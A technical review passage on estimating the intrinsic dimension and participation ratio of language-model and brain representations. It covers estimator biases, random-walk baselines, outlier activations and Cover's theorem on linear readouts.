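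where $B$ is the beta function, which here only makes the total probability equal 1. A computer searches for the *d* that makes the observed ratios most probable. Setting $n_1 = 1$ recovers TwoNN. The formula hides a simple idea: a ball that holds twice as many points should have about twice the volume, so $\mu^d$ should be about 2. If the 32nd neighbour of a typical point lies at distance 10 and the 64th at 10.35, then *d* is about log 2 / log 1.035, or 20.

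Wider neighbourhoods help when the data are noisy. Denti and colleagues placed 5,000 points along a spiral in three dimensions and added noise to their positions. The position along the spiral is the only free variable, so the true intrinsic dimension is 1.

| Estimator | Neighbours compared | Estimate (truth: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| TwoNN | 1st and 2nd | 2.99 |
| GRIDE | 2nd and 4th | 3.01 |
| GRIDE | 100th and 200th | 2.70 |
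| GRIDE | 250th and 500th | 1.56 |
| GRIDE | 750th and 1,500th | 1.00 |

At short range, the points fill all three dimensions because the jitter does. The 95% confidence interval for TwoNN ran from 2.91 to 3.08, so the interval can be narrow even when the scale is wrong. Estimating the dimension correctly required neighbourhoods that contained nearly a third of the data.

When the true dimension is unknown, researchers usually choose the scale by plotting the estimate against the neighbourhood size and looking for a plateau. Cheng and colleagues did this for every combination of language model and text collection in their study and found that a neighbourhood size of about 32 suited nearly all of them. Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues (2024) automated the choice in *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification*. Their procedure enlarges each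 point's neighbourhood until a statistical test detects a change in density, re-estimates the dimension, and repeats until the estimate settles. They warn that noise inflates the estimate at small scales and that curvature can inflate it at large ones.

### How far the estimates miss

In high dimensions, even a point's nearest neighbours are far away. If 5,000 points fill a ball of radius 1 evenly, the radius around the centre expected to contain one point is 0.014 in two dimensions, 0.65 in 20 dimensions and 0.99 in 1,000 dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, the "small" neighbourhood in which an estimator assumes constant density therefore spans nearly the whole cloud. Levina and Bickel reported that their estimates fell below the true dimension as it grew, as did those of the other methods they tested, and attributed this to the shortage of points within small spheres. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues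 (2025), in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, note that the number of points needed to explore a region fully grows exponentially with its dimension.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, measured this underestimation at dimensions closer to those of modern networks. They drew 5,000 points uniformly from balls of known dimension, 20 times for each dimension, and applied TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator. Both underestimated the dimension, and the error grew drastically as the true dimension increased. Changing the number of neighbours did not fix this. Placing a 50-dimensional ball in a higher-dimensional space made little difference, so the error comes from the dimension of the data, not that of the space around it.

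Noise can push an estimate of intrinsic dimension (ID) above the true dimension, so the estimate is not always the lower bound that researchers often call it. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) reports a calibration using 500 points on spheres of known dimension, with slight noise (0.05 per coordinate) added in a 32-dimensional space. TwoNN estimated the dimension of a circle, which is 1, as 18.7. If the circle has radius 1, its points are about 0.013 apart along the circumference, while the noise moves two copies of the same point about 0.4 apart. The nearest neighbours therefore reflect the noise. The paper discards all its ID measurements.

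### Why the true dimension cannot rise

If the estimates were merely too low by a consistent amount, comparisons between layers would still be sound. Schulte and Rügamer argue that they are not. Their argument starts from the pointwise dimension, the quantity that TwoNN, the maximum-likelihood estimator and GRIDE would all reach with unlimited data. For a probability distribution $P$ it is

$$d_P(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log P(B(x,r))}{\log r},$$

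where $P(B(x,r))$ is the probability of landing within distance $r$ of $x$. This is the $r^d$ rule again, now at vanishingly small distances.

A function is Lipschitz if there is some constant *L* such that it never moves two points more than *L* times as far apart as they were. Schulte and Rügamer prove that no Lipschitz function can raise the pointwise dimension. Let the function carry $x$ to $y$, and let $Q$ be the distribution of the outputs. Every point within $\rho$ of $x$ ends up within $L\rho$ of $y$, so the small ball around $y$ holds at least as much probability as the one around $x$:

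$$Q(B(y, L\rho)) \ \ge\ P(B(x, \rho)) .$$

Now take logarithms and divide by $\log(L\rho)$. For small $\rho$ this number is negative, so the inequality reverses:

$$\frac{\log Q(B(y,L\rho))}{\log (L\rho)} \ \le\ \frac{\log P(B(x,\rho))}{\log \rho + \log L}.$$

As $\rho$ shrinks, $\log\rho$ goes to $-\infty$ and the constant $\log L$ becomes negligible, so $d_Q(y) \le d_P(x)$. A function with bounded stretch can fold, flatten or crumple a two-dimensional sheet, but it cannot turn it into a three-dimensional solid.

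Most parts of a neural network are Lipschitz, including matrix multiplications, the usual activation functions, normalisation and the addition of a layer's output to the residual stream. Standard attention is Lipschitz only if its inputs are bounded, so Schulte and Rügamer restrict their claim for attention to bounded sets of inputs. The pointwise dimension can therefore only stay level or fall from one layer to the next. Yet when Schulte and Rügamer ran GRIDE on the final-token states of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, the estimates rose through the early layers of all three models, as they do in most published studies.

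The contradiction is clearest for image networks in which each layer's full output depends only on the full output of the layer before. A language model's prompt cloud contains only the last token's state, and attention adds information from earlier tokens to that state at every layer. If 10,000 prompts all ended in the same word, their last-token embeddings would be a single point, with dimension zero, and later layers could spread them out without violating the theorem. The theorem limits the dimension of all the tokens' states taken together, but the measured cloud includes only the last token's.

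Schulte and Rügamer also show that the true dimension of a language model's hidden states is zero at every layer. Because a vocabulary is finite, the possible prompts of finite length can be listed one by one, and a deterministic model gives at most one new hidden state per layer for each position in each prompt. The attainable states can therefore be listed too, and each has some positive probability $c$. Every ball around such a state, however small, has probability at least $c$. As the ball's radius $r$ shrinks, $\log r$ falls without limit while the log of the ball's probability stays between $\log c$ and zero, so the ratio that defines the pointwise dimension goes to zero. Schulte and Rügamer do not extend this result to images, because one can imagine a smooth change from one picture to another but not from one word to another.

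The dimension of zero is correct, but researchers cannot measure it. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10²³⁵ possible passages of 50 tokens, and a sample of 10,000 is far too sparse to show that the individual states are isolated. It is reasonable to treat the states as continuous, just as we call a printed photograph a surface at reading distance although it is a finite set of dots. Binnie and colleagues make the more general point that a sufficiently wiggly curve can pass through any finite set of points, so intrinsic dimension is a property of the distribution behind a data set, not of the data set itself.

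### What the estimates follow instead

The estimates rise and fall in a similar way in models trained independently, so Schulte and Rügamer looked for what else might drive them. In all three language models, the distances between neighbours grow with depth. In the early layers, the distances to the 1st and 2nd neighbours grow by about the same amount as those to the 32nd and 64th, which pushes the ratios towards 1 and the estimates up.

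If a point's first two neighbours lie at distances 10.0 and 10.4, the ratio is 1.04 and the intrinsic dimension estimated from that point alone is about 25. If the next layer moves both neighbours 10 units further away, to 20.0 and 20.4, the ratio falls to 1.02 and the estimate doubles to about 50. If the layer instead doubles both distances, to 20.0 and 20.8, the ratio and the estimate don't change.

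Schulte and Rügamer ruled out two explanations for the growing distances. The width stays at 4,096 throughout, and the average cosine similarity between prompts hardly changes with depth. But the hidden states grow longer in step with the distances. The researchers suggest that the model expands the cloud of states as it adds the context that distinguishes each prompt. This can only be part of the explanation, because lengthening every state by the same factor would not change the ratios between distances. The expansion must also separate close neighbours by proportionally more than distant ones.

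They also compared the estimates with the von Neumann entropy of the spectrum, which is the logarithm of the effective rank. In both the language models and the image models they tested, the entropy and the ID estimates change across layers in closely similar ways. They propose that both reflect how widely the variance spreads over linear directions. If so, a rise in both ID and effective rank may be a single change measured in two ways.

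The two curves have similar shapes over depth, but the quantities are not interchangeable. With enough points from the winding curve at the start of this section, an ID estimate would be close to 1 and the effective rank close to 100. The two also scale differently with model width. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* reports TwoNN estimates of around ten for models of very different widths, while the number of components that cover 99% of the variance grows in proportion to the width.

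### A statistic with a scale attached

Facco and colleagues answered this kind of objection in 2017. A flexible molecule of *N* atoms has 3*N* coordinates, and with unlimited data an estimator should return 3*N*. That number is useless to a chemist because most of those motions are tiny. A chemist needs the number of "soft" directions, in which the molecule can move appreciably, and only an estimate at a suitable scale can find it. On this view, the estimate is meant to describe a finite scale, so a proof that the limit at zero distance is zero, or cannot rise, does not invalidate it.

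The participation ratio (PR) also has a finite-scale version. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes a method that computes the PR only from points within a radius *r* and looks for a plateau as *r* varies. On the winding curve, this local PR would be about 1 for a small radius and 100 for one that contains the whole curve, and both values describe the curve accurately.

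The reply successfully defends the measurement but gives up much of the interpretation. A GRIDE value does summarise how quickly neighbours accumulate at a stated distance. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found in six language models that sentence structures linguists class as more complex, such as clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses, gave higher estimates than simpler ones. That finding holds even if the hidden states are zero-dimensional. But the estimate then needs evidence of this kind to give it meaning, because it can no longer be interpreted as a literal dimension. Changing the scale can even change what the estimate describes. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) found that the estimate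 shifts once the neighbourhood is too large to contain only prompts ending in the same word.

An intrinsic dimension estimate of about 20 describes the spacing between neighbouring activations for a particular model, layer, set of texts and neighbourhood size. For example, it may mean that, among 10,000 final-token states at one layer, a state's 64th nearest neighbour is typically 3.5% further away than its 32nd, as it would be in an even 20-dimensional cloud. This doesn't show that 20 coordinates would be enough to reconstruct the states, or that the model ignores the rest of its width, since the same states may spread their variance over a thousand linear directions. It also doesn't show that the model has at least 20 degrees of freedom, because a noisy circle can produce an estimate almost as high. Saying that "the model uses about 20 dimensions" therefore overstates the result.

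## How sample size, path length and outliers change the measured value

The participation ratio (PR) needs no choice of neighbourhood, but its value still depends on how many hidden states are sampled, whether they are independent or follow one another along a path, and whether a few are much larger than the rest.

### Too few samples

Chun and colleagues worked out how far a small sample lowers the PR. Suppose an experiment records *Q* neurons for each of *P* inputs, and call the value that unlimited inputs and neurons would give the true PR. If the states have similar lengths and *P*, *Q* and the true PR are all large, then on average

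$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}} .$$

The reciprocal of the measured participation ratio (PR) is approximately the sum of the reciprocals of the number of prompts, the number of neurons recorded and the true PR, so the measured value is always below the smallest of the three. Neuroscientists need the neuron term because their instruments record only some of the neurons in a brain region. The term drops out for language models because researchers can read every coordinate of a hidden state. If the true PR is 200, the measured value is 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67, with 100 prompts and about 167 with 1,000 prompts.

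| True PR | Measured from 100 states | From 1,000 states | From 10,000 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 200 | 67 | 167 | 196 |
| 2,000 | 95 | 667 | 1,667 |

With 100 states, a tenfold difference in the true value, from 200 to 2,000, shrinks to a difference between 67 and 95.

The 1/*P* term comes from comparing states with themselves. Leave out the centring step for simplicity, and suppose that all *P* states have length 1. Written with inner products between states, the PR is then

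$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lVert h_i\rVert^2\right)^2}{\sum_{i,j} (h_i \cdot h_j)^2} = \frac{P^2}{\sum_{i,j} (h_i \cdot h_j)^2} .$$

The denominator sums over all *P*² pairs of states. The *P* pairs that match a state with itself each add 1, regardless of how many dimensions the cloud has. Each of the other pairs adds a squared cosine, which averages 1/PR<sub>true</sub> for independently drawn states. After dividing by *P*², the self-pairs contribute 1/*P* and the rest contribute almost exactly 1/PR<sub>true</sub>.

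The remedy is to average only over pairs of different states. Chun and colleagues do this for the full, centred formula, which takes more work because the subtracted mean already contains the states being compared. Some terms therefore involve four states at once, and all four must differ, so the method needs at least four states. Their method gives unbiased estimates of the numerator and the denominator, but dividing one by the other reintroduces a small bias, which they found negligible except in very small samples.

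The first test of the method used artificial data with a known dimensionality of 50. Each artificial neuron computed a weighted sum of 50 random features, plus a little noise. For 200 inputs and 100 neurons, the law above predicts an ordinary PR of about 29. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over wide ranges of input and neuron counts.

The language-model test used Llama 3's last-token activations for 483 sentences in each of nine languages, including English, Korean and Kazakh. The ordinary participation ratio (PR) of the last layer depended on the number of sentences included, but the corrected PR hardly did. Correcting only for the number of neurons made no visible difference, as expected when every coordinate is recorded.

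They also compared layers using only a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language. The ordinary PR was much too low at every layer, but its profile over depth had roughly the right shape. This follows from the law, since a higher true value always gives a higher measured value when the sample size is fixed. The corrected profile had finer detail because the ordinary PR understates differences between layers when the sample is small. With 48 sentences, true values of 50 and 100 would be measured as about 24 and 32, so a doubling looks like a rise of a third.

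Comparisons between samples of different sizes are much less reliable. A layer with a true PR of 200 measures 67 from 100 states, while one with a true PR of 80 measures 74 from 1,000 states, which reverses their order. *Intention Collapse* addresses this by repeating its measurements on subsets of 25 to 200 prompts, and finds that the differences between its prompting conditions persist. This supports the direction of those differences but not their size, because 25 centred prompts cannot give a PR above 24.

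The measured PR can also be too high. Software sometimes adds a small constant, called a ridge, to every eigenvalue to keep a calculation stable. If ten eigenvalues of a 4,096-dimensional covariance equal 1 and the rest are zero, the PR is 10. Adding 0.01 to all of them raises it to about 245. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports both this inflation and the sampling bias in its own estimates. Its solution is to split the contexts into two halves and compute the PR from the covariance between them, because the sampling errors in the two halves are unrelated.

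### Why a random walk reads as 2.5

Chun and colleagues assume independently sampled states. States at the last tokens of unrelated prompts are nearly independent, but successive states on a path are not, and this dependence can change the PR drastically.

A set of 100 independent random vectors in 4,096 dimensions has a PR of about 98, or 97 after centring. Adding the same vectors one at a time gives 100 running sums, which form a random walk. These points span 99 directions after centring, but their PR is about 2.5.

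The proof starts from the inner products. Two independent directions in a space this large are nearly at right angles, so if each step $\xi_t$ has length 1, its inner product with any other step is close to zero. The walk's positions are $x_t = \xi_1 + \dots + \xi_t$. Positions *s* and *t* have in common exactly the steps up to the earlier of the two, so

$$x_s \cdot x_t \approx \min(s,t) .$$

The eigenvalues of this token-by-token matrix, after centring, are also the nonzero eigenvalues of the covariance, up to a constant that cancels in the PR. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, found them by undoing the sum. Taking differences between successive positions turns the walk back into its steps, and independent steps contain slow and fast fluctuations in equal measure. For a long walk of *n* steps, the eigenvectors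 are waves of the form $\cos(\pi k t/n)$, with *k* half-cycles over the length of the walk. Taking differences twice multiplies such a wave by $-2[1-\cos(\pi k/n)]$, so summing must divide by the size of that factor:

$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{2\left[1-\cos(\pi k/n)\right]} \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2 k^2} .$$

The approximation uses $1-\cos x \approx x^2/2$ for small *x*. Summation therefore amplifies slow waves far more than fast ones. Because $\sum 1/k^2 = \pi^2/6$, the share of variance in component *k* is $p_k = 6/(\pi^2 k^2)$, which gives the first component 61%. And because $\sum 1/k^4 = \pi^4/90$,

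$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2} = \left(\frac{36}{\pi^4}\cdot\frac{\pi^4}{90}\right)^{-1} = \frac{90}{36} = 2.5 .$$

The length *n* cancels, so a walk of 10,000 steps has the same value as a walk of 100. Other measures also fall, but less far. The effective rank of a long walk is about 5, and Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein calculate that 12 components cover 95% of the variance.

Researchers often plot how a neural network's weights move through a few principal components during training. A smooth arc in such a plot is poor evidence that the path has structure, because a random walk also traces a smooth parabola on the first two components, $\cos(\pi t/n)$ against $\cos(2\pi t/n)$. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched this prediction closely. The variances from training ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, resembled those of a random walk with drift, which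 is a constant push in one direction. In a long walk, the drift dominates the first component, which brings the PR down towards 1.

### What that means for text and for depth

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a token's path through the layers is a running sum, and the natural baseline for it is a random walk. If the layers' updates were completely unrelated, a path through 64 recorded points would have a participation ratio (PR) of about 2.5, although it could span 63 directions. A PR of 2 or 3 is therefore not evidence that the computation runs in two or three dimensions.

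Real updates vary in size. In Llama 3.1 8B, Fernando and Guitchounts found that the steps between recorded points get longer with depth, most steeply in the last third of the model. Longer late steps lower the baseline somewhat. For instance, if the squared step length grew in proportion to depth, the same calculation would give 2.33 instead of 2.5. They also found most coordinates correlate above 0.8 from one recorded point to the next, even in the earliest layers. A running sum tends to produce such correlations whatever the layers compute.

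The model computes each token's state afresh from the text so far, so a token trajectory is not a running sum. Its states are still unlikely to be independent draws. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein treat an intermediate case, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which each state keeps a fraction *ρ* of the previous one and adds a new random term. The process is a random walk at *ρ* = 1, and its states are independent at *ρ* = 0.

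The pair-counting argument gives the PR in between. Two states *m* tokens apart have a squared cosine of about $\rho^{2m}$, and averaging over all pairs of a path much longer than its memory gives

$$\mathrm{PR} \approx n\,\frac{1-\rho^2}{1+\rho^2} ,$$

provided that the space has many more dimensions than this. With *ρ* = 0.9, a passage of 1,000 tokens reads as about 105, and with *ρ* = 0.99 as about 10. Neither number says how many directions the model could use. Both mostly reflect how long the passage is compared with how quickly its states change, and a passage twice as long would read about twice as high. Chun and colleagues' correction does not repair this, because it drops only the pairs in which a state meets itself and keeps the pairs of adjacent tokens, which are nearly as alike.

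A quick additional check is the PR of the differences between successive states. For the random walk, the PR is 2.5 for the states and 97 for the differences. If the differences also have a low PR, the path is confined to few directions, unlike a random walk.

### Neighbours in time

Adjacent points on a path cause a different problem for estimates of intrinsic dimension, which rely on distances between near neighbours. On a smooth path, the points closest to a given state are usually those just before and just after it, and their number grows in proportion to the search radius. *Using Curvature to Select the Time Lag for Delay Reconstruction* (2020) notes that if every point within that radius is an immediate neighbour in time, the correlation dimension comes out as 1, which is the dimension of the path and not of the region it passes through.

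The usual precaution is the Theiler window, which Theiler proposed in 1986. It ignores every pair of points whose positions in the sequence differ by at most *w* steps, where the researcher chooses *w*. Any neighbours that remain come from the path returning to the same region. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) applies such a window to quantities recorded from neural networks, using neighbour counts much like those that estimate the dimension of hidden states.

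The right window width is harder to settle. *Practical implementation of nonlinear time series methods*, which describes the TISEAN software package, advises a generous choice and warns that a window equal to the series' correlation time can be too short. For some processes dominated by slow fluctuations, such as a random walk, the window would have to be about as long as the whole series. In thousands of dimensions, a random walk practically never returns to where it has been, so no window leaves it any useful neighbours.

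Without a window, the estimated dimension of a high-dimensional random walk depends almost entirely on which neighbours the estimator compares. The distance between two points on the walk grows with the square root of the number of steps between them. A point's 32nd nearest neighbour is 16 steps away and its 64th is 32 steps away, so the ratio of their distances is √2, and the GRIDE estimator, which compares such pairs, gives about 2. TwoNN uses only the two nearest neighbours, which are the points one step before and one step after. In 4,096 dimensions, two random steps have almost the same length, so the ratio is close to 1, and TwoNN gives about 80 for normally distributed steps.

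A window that excludes pairs of points close in time can also make the estimate less accurate. Koo and Ju (2026), in *Finite-size occupancy scaling of apparent fractal dimensions in stochastic trajectories*, simulated random walks in four dimensions, where the path has a true dimension of 2. A random subsample of the points gave a correlation dimension of 2.00, but excluding pairs within 100 steps of each other instead gave 3.09. They argue that when one observes the path directly, points close in time are also genuine neighbours in space, so excluding those pairs removes real fine detail.

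Whether to use a window, which excludes pairs of points close together in time, therefore depends on the question. Someone measuring the dimension of the path itself should keep those pairs. The claim about expressive capacity concerns the region of state space that a model uses, so the window is appropriate there, as long as enough pairs remain in which the path returns close to an earlier point.

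### Outlier coordinates and the first token

As the worked spectrum showed earlier, a direction that holds much of the variance limits the PR, however the rest is spread. A single outlier coordinate can create such a direction. If 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates have equal variances and the standard deviation of one of them grows a hundredfold, the PR drops from 4,096 to about 2.

Trained transformers produce massive activations, which are values in a few coordinates that can be a thousand or more times larger than typical ones. They appear mostly on the first token of a text, and sometimes on delimiters such as punctuation. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that layers near the start of the model add these values to the residual stream, and layers near the end cancel them by adding the opposite values. Measurements in the middle layers are therefore the most susceptible to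 distortion by these outliers.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved how strongly one such token limits the spectrum. Let *M* be the squared length of the first token's state $x_0$ and *R* the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest squared singular value of the uncentred token matrix then satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2 \ \ge\ M + \alpha R ,$$

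where *α*, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other states line up with $x_0$. The reason is that $\sigma_1^2$ is the greatest total squared projection that the states have onto any one direction. Projecting onto the direction of $x_0$ already yields *M* from the first token and *αR* from the others.

In a passage of 450 tokens whose first state is 100 times as long as each of the others, *M* is 10,000 and *R* is 449 in units of the typical squared length. The top direction accounts for at least 95.7% of the total squared length even if *α* is zero, so the PR is at most 1.1. Replacing the other 449 states with any others of the same length would not change this limit.

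Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran 7,500 mathematics problems through six models, including Llama 3 8B and Pythia 6.9B. The entropy of the token matrix fell in the same layers where the length of the first token's vector rose sharply, with an average correlation of −0.9 between the two changes. When they removed what the first layer's feed-forward part adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B, that token's vector stayed within about twice the length of the others, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. This is strong evidence that one token causes most of the apparent compression, at least in measurements that include it and do not subtract the mean.

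Subtracting the mean does not solve this problem. In the 450-token example, the mean contains only 1/450 of the giant state, so nearly all of its length survives centring and the PR stays at about 1.1. The researcher has to leave the token out. Dropping only special start-of-text tokens can miss it. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B has no such token and still develops the massive activation. The paper also finds that the massive state, once formed, keeps nearly the same direction and size across inputs and through the middle layers. A prompt cloud made entirely of such states would have little variance, because centring removes whatever all the rows have in common. Most prompt clouds don't contain these states anyway, because they use the last token of each text.

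Centring does solve the problem of a shared mean direction, as it did for the single-layer model discussed earlier. A shared mean direction corresponds to a large *α* in the inequality above. When all the states point roughly the same way, the uncentred matrix is close to rank one even without a giant token.

Outlier tokens also reduce the effective sample size. In the more general form of Chun and colleagues' law, 1/*P* becomes 1/(*Pψ*), where *ψ* is roughly the fraction of inputs with large states. If one of 100 tokens has an activation vector ten times as long as the others, *Pψ* is about 3.9. The uncentred PR cannot exceed this, because the long vector's inner product with itself adds a large term to the denominator.

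### What a reported value must state

Recent work makes these choices in different ways. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) subtracts the mean before it computes an effective rank. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same kind of formula to each batch of tokens, with no centring step in its description, and averages the results. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026), which aims to speed up text generation, computes an entropy from all the tokens of one sequence, also with no centring step in its definition. Their numbers are not on a common scale. For someone else to compare a value with their own, a paper needs to give:

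- the model, layer and width, and what the rows are: the tokens of one text, one token's layers, or the last tokens of many texts;
- the number of rows, with either a corrected estimate or the value from half as many rows;
- for a path, the value of a random walk of the same length, or the value for the differences between successive states;
- which mean the researchers subtracted, if any, and whether they rescaled the coordinates;
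- whether the first token and any outlier coordinates are in the data, preferably with results for both cases;
- the exact formula, including whether it uses eigenvalues or singular values, any ridge, and any averaging over batches or texts;
- for intrinsic dimension, the range of neighbours or distances and the width of any Theiler window. For the related box-counting dimension of a path, Koo and Ju also ask for evidence of how the estimate changes with the number of points, and for a check against a less biased estimator.

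## Theory: what a linear readout gains and loses from more dimensions

A paper can report all of these details and still not show whether a high PR is useful. The best argument that it is useful comes from the theory of linear readouts. In 1965 Thomas Cover calculated how many ways a linear readout can divide a set of points into two groups, and this number rises steeply with the dimension.

### Counting labellings

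Four points on a plane, in the directions 0°, 30°, 60° and 90° from the origin, can each be coloured red or blue, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible colourings. A straight line through the origin produces one of these colourings if one side is red and the other blue. As the line turns through a full circle, the colouring changes only when the line crosses a point, and it crosses each point twice. Lines through the origin can therefore produce only 8 of the 16 colourings.

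Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the general result by adding one point at a time. Let $C(p,N)$ be the number of labellings of $p$ points in $N$ dimensions that a flat boundary through the origin can separate. For some of these labellings, one can move the boundary until it passes exactly through the new point. A tiny tilt then puts the point on either side, so each such labelling becomes two. For all the others, the earlier points already fix the side on which the new one falls, and each remains a single labelling. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so $C(p,N-1)$ labellings split in two, and

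$$C(p+1,N) = C(p,N) + C(p,N-1), \qquad C(p,N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i} .$$

For four points in two dimensions this gives 2(1 + 3) = 8, the same count as turning the line gave. The formula assumes only general position, which means that any $N$ or fewer of the points are linearly independent. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) calls this a rather weak condition, since several kinds of randomly drawn points meet it with probability 1.

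A free threshold gives a readout one more dimension, because it acts like the weight on an extra coordinate that equals 1 for every point. The earlier four dots at the corners of a square then count as points in three dimensions, and a line can produce 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 colourings. In the other two, opposite corners share a colour and adjacent corners differ. If one corner is lifted off the page, a plane can produce those two as well.

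If there are no more points than dimensions, a readout can produce every labelling. If there are twice as many points as dimensions, it can produce half of them, because the sum then covers the first $N$ of $2N$ binomial coefficients, which are symmetric. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) expresses this as a capacity of two points per dimension. In large spaces, the fraction of labellings a readout can produce drops sharply around that value. In 4,096 dimensions, it can produce half of all labellings of 8,192 points, nearly all if there are 10% fewer points, and almost none if there are 10% more.

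### Which dimension the theorem counts

The $N$ in Cover's formula is the dimension of the space the points span, which can be far below the width. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, extended the count to points that are not in general position. Their bounds use the rank $r$ and the Kruskal rank $s$, the largest number such that every set of $s$ points is linearly independent. If $s$ is smaller than $r$, the number of separable labellings lies strictly between $C(p,s)$ and $C(p,r)$. For example, three independent vectors and the sum of the first two have $s = 2$ and $r = 3$. A linear readout can produce 12 labellings of these four points, between the 8 for two dimensions and the 14 for three.

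The linear span of a curved set, not its intrinsic dimension, limits a linear readout. The winding curve with 100 equal eigenvalues has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but its points span 100 directions, so a readout can produce half of all labellings of 200 of them. The gap is smaller for grid cells in the rat brain. *Dimensionality* (Perich, 2026) describes their activity as lying on a two-dimensional, doughnut-shaped surface that occupies about six linear dimensions. A linear readout therefore has about six directions to work with, although two coordinates are enough to locate the rat.

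Häberle and Bölcskei also show that the capacity of a data set with several parts is twice the number of directions spanned by its lowest-dimensional part. Suppose the hidden states for one kind of text span ten directions, while the states for all other text span thousands. The capacity is then 20, because a sample might come entirely from the ten-direction part, but the PR computed over all the texts together could be in the hundreds.

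Cover's theorem does not take into account how much variance each direction holds, which is all the PR depends on. The earlier spectrum with one eigenvalue of 100 and a hundred eigenvalues of 1 has a PR of about 4, yet its points span 101 directions. By Cover's count, a linear readout can produce slightly more labellings of these points than of points with a hundred equal eigenvalues, which have a PR of 100. In practice, a low-variance direction helps only if the readout can give it a large weight without also amplifying noise.

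### The limit on next-token scores

A language model's last step is itself a set of linear readouts, one for each token in the vocabulary. Stack the final hidden states for *n* contexts as the rows of a matrix $H$ and the tokens' output vectors as the rows of a matrix $W$. The scores are

$$S = H W^{\top},$$

and since $H$ has only *d* columns, the rank of $S$ cannot exceed the width *d*, however many contexts and tokens there are. Turning scores into log-probabilities subtracts one number from each row, which can raise the rank by at most one. Yang and colleagues drew attention to this limit in 2018 and called it the softmax bottleneck, after the function that converts scores to probabilities.

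GPT-2 medium computes 50,257 token scores from 1,024 numbers, so it cannot set the scores independently. If one token's output vector lay exactly halfway between those of two others, its score would always be the average of theirs, and the model could never give it the single highest score. This limit can reduce accuracy in narrow models. Yang and colleagues avoided it by mixing several sets of probabilities, which improved text prediction in models a few hundred coordinates wide. But the limit is on the scores' rank, and a low PR in the last layer doesn't mean that this rank is low, because the output matrix can multiply a low-variance direction by a large number.

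### Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex

Neuroscientists have used Cover's argument to explain why so many neurons respond to odd combinations of variables. Take a task with two variables, such as a sound's loudness and a light's brightness, with ten possible values each. *Why neurons mix* (Fusi, Miller and Rigotti, 2016) calculates that if every neuron responds to only one variable, the responses to the 100 combinations span at most 19 dimensions. Neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity, whose response to a combination is not the sum of their responses to its parts, can raise the number to 100. A linear readout can recover the loudness or the brightness in either case. The extra dimensions matter for decisions that depend on both variables together, such as responding only when the sound is loud and the light is dim, or when the sound is quiet and the light is bright.

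All three had worked on an experiment that tested this in monkeys. Two monkeys saw two objects one after the other and remembered both through a delay. They then either judged whether a second sequence matched the first or looked at the two objects in the order they had appeared. With four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two kinds of test, there were 24 conditions, which can be split into two groups in 2²⁴ ways. The researchers analysed 237 neurons in the prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, and estimated how many of these splits a linear readout could learn from some trials and reproduce on others. They used the base-2 logarithm of that number as their measure of dimensionality, so the maximum was 24.

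The dimensionality of the neural activity reached its maximum during the delay after the second object, once the researchers had enlarged the population with resampled versions of the recorded neurons. The activity of simulated neurons that each responded to one aspect of the task stayed below 8 dimensions, which reduces the number of possible splits from 16.8 million to fewer than 256. When the monkeys made mistakes in the recall test, the dimensionality fell, although a readout could still identify both objects from the activity. Fusi and colleagues conclude that the monkeys remembered the objects, and that the mistakes came from a failure to mix the information into a form that simple readouts could use.

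This is good evidence that dimensionality and performance are linked, because both varied while the animals and the task stayed the same, but it is still a correlation. The measure is stricter than a PR because it includes only the splits that generalize to new trials.

Later work found that learning can reduce dimensionality. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded 376 neurons while two macaques learned a new rule. The animals saw a colour followed by a shape, and blue with square and green with diamond predicted a reward, while the other two pairings did not. Neither feature predicts the reward alone, so this has the same structure as the square with matching opposite corners. Early in learning, a readout could recover the colour, the shape and their combination. By the last of four stages, colour and shape were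 harder to read out, but the combination that predicted the reward was not. The shapes were also narrow or broad, which made eight kinds of trial, and a readout's average accuracy over all 35 ways of dividing these into equal halves fell. The share of variance in the first principal component rose from 47% to 58%. High dimensionality allowed the animals to learn many possible rules, and most of the extra dimensions disappeared once they knew which rule applied.

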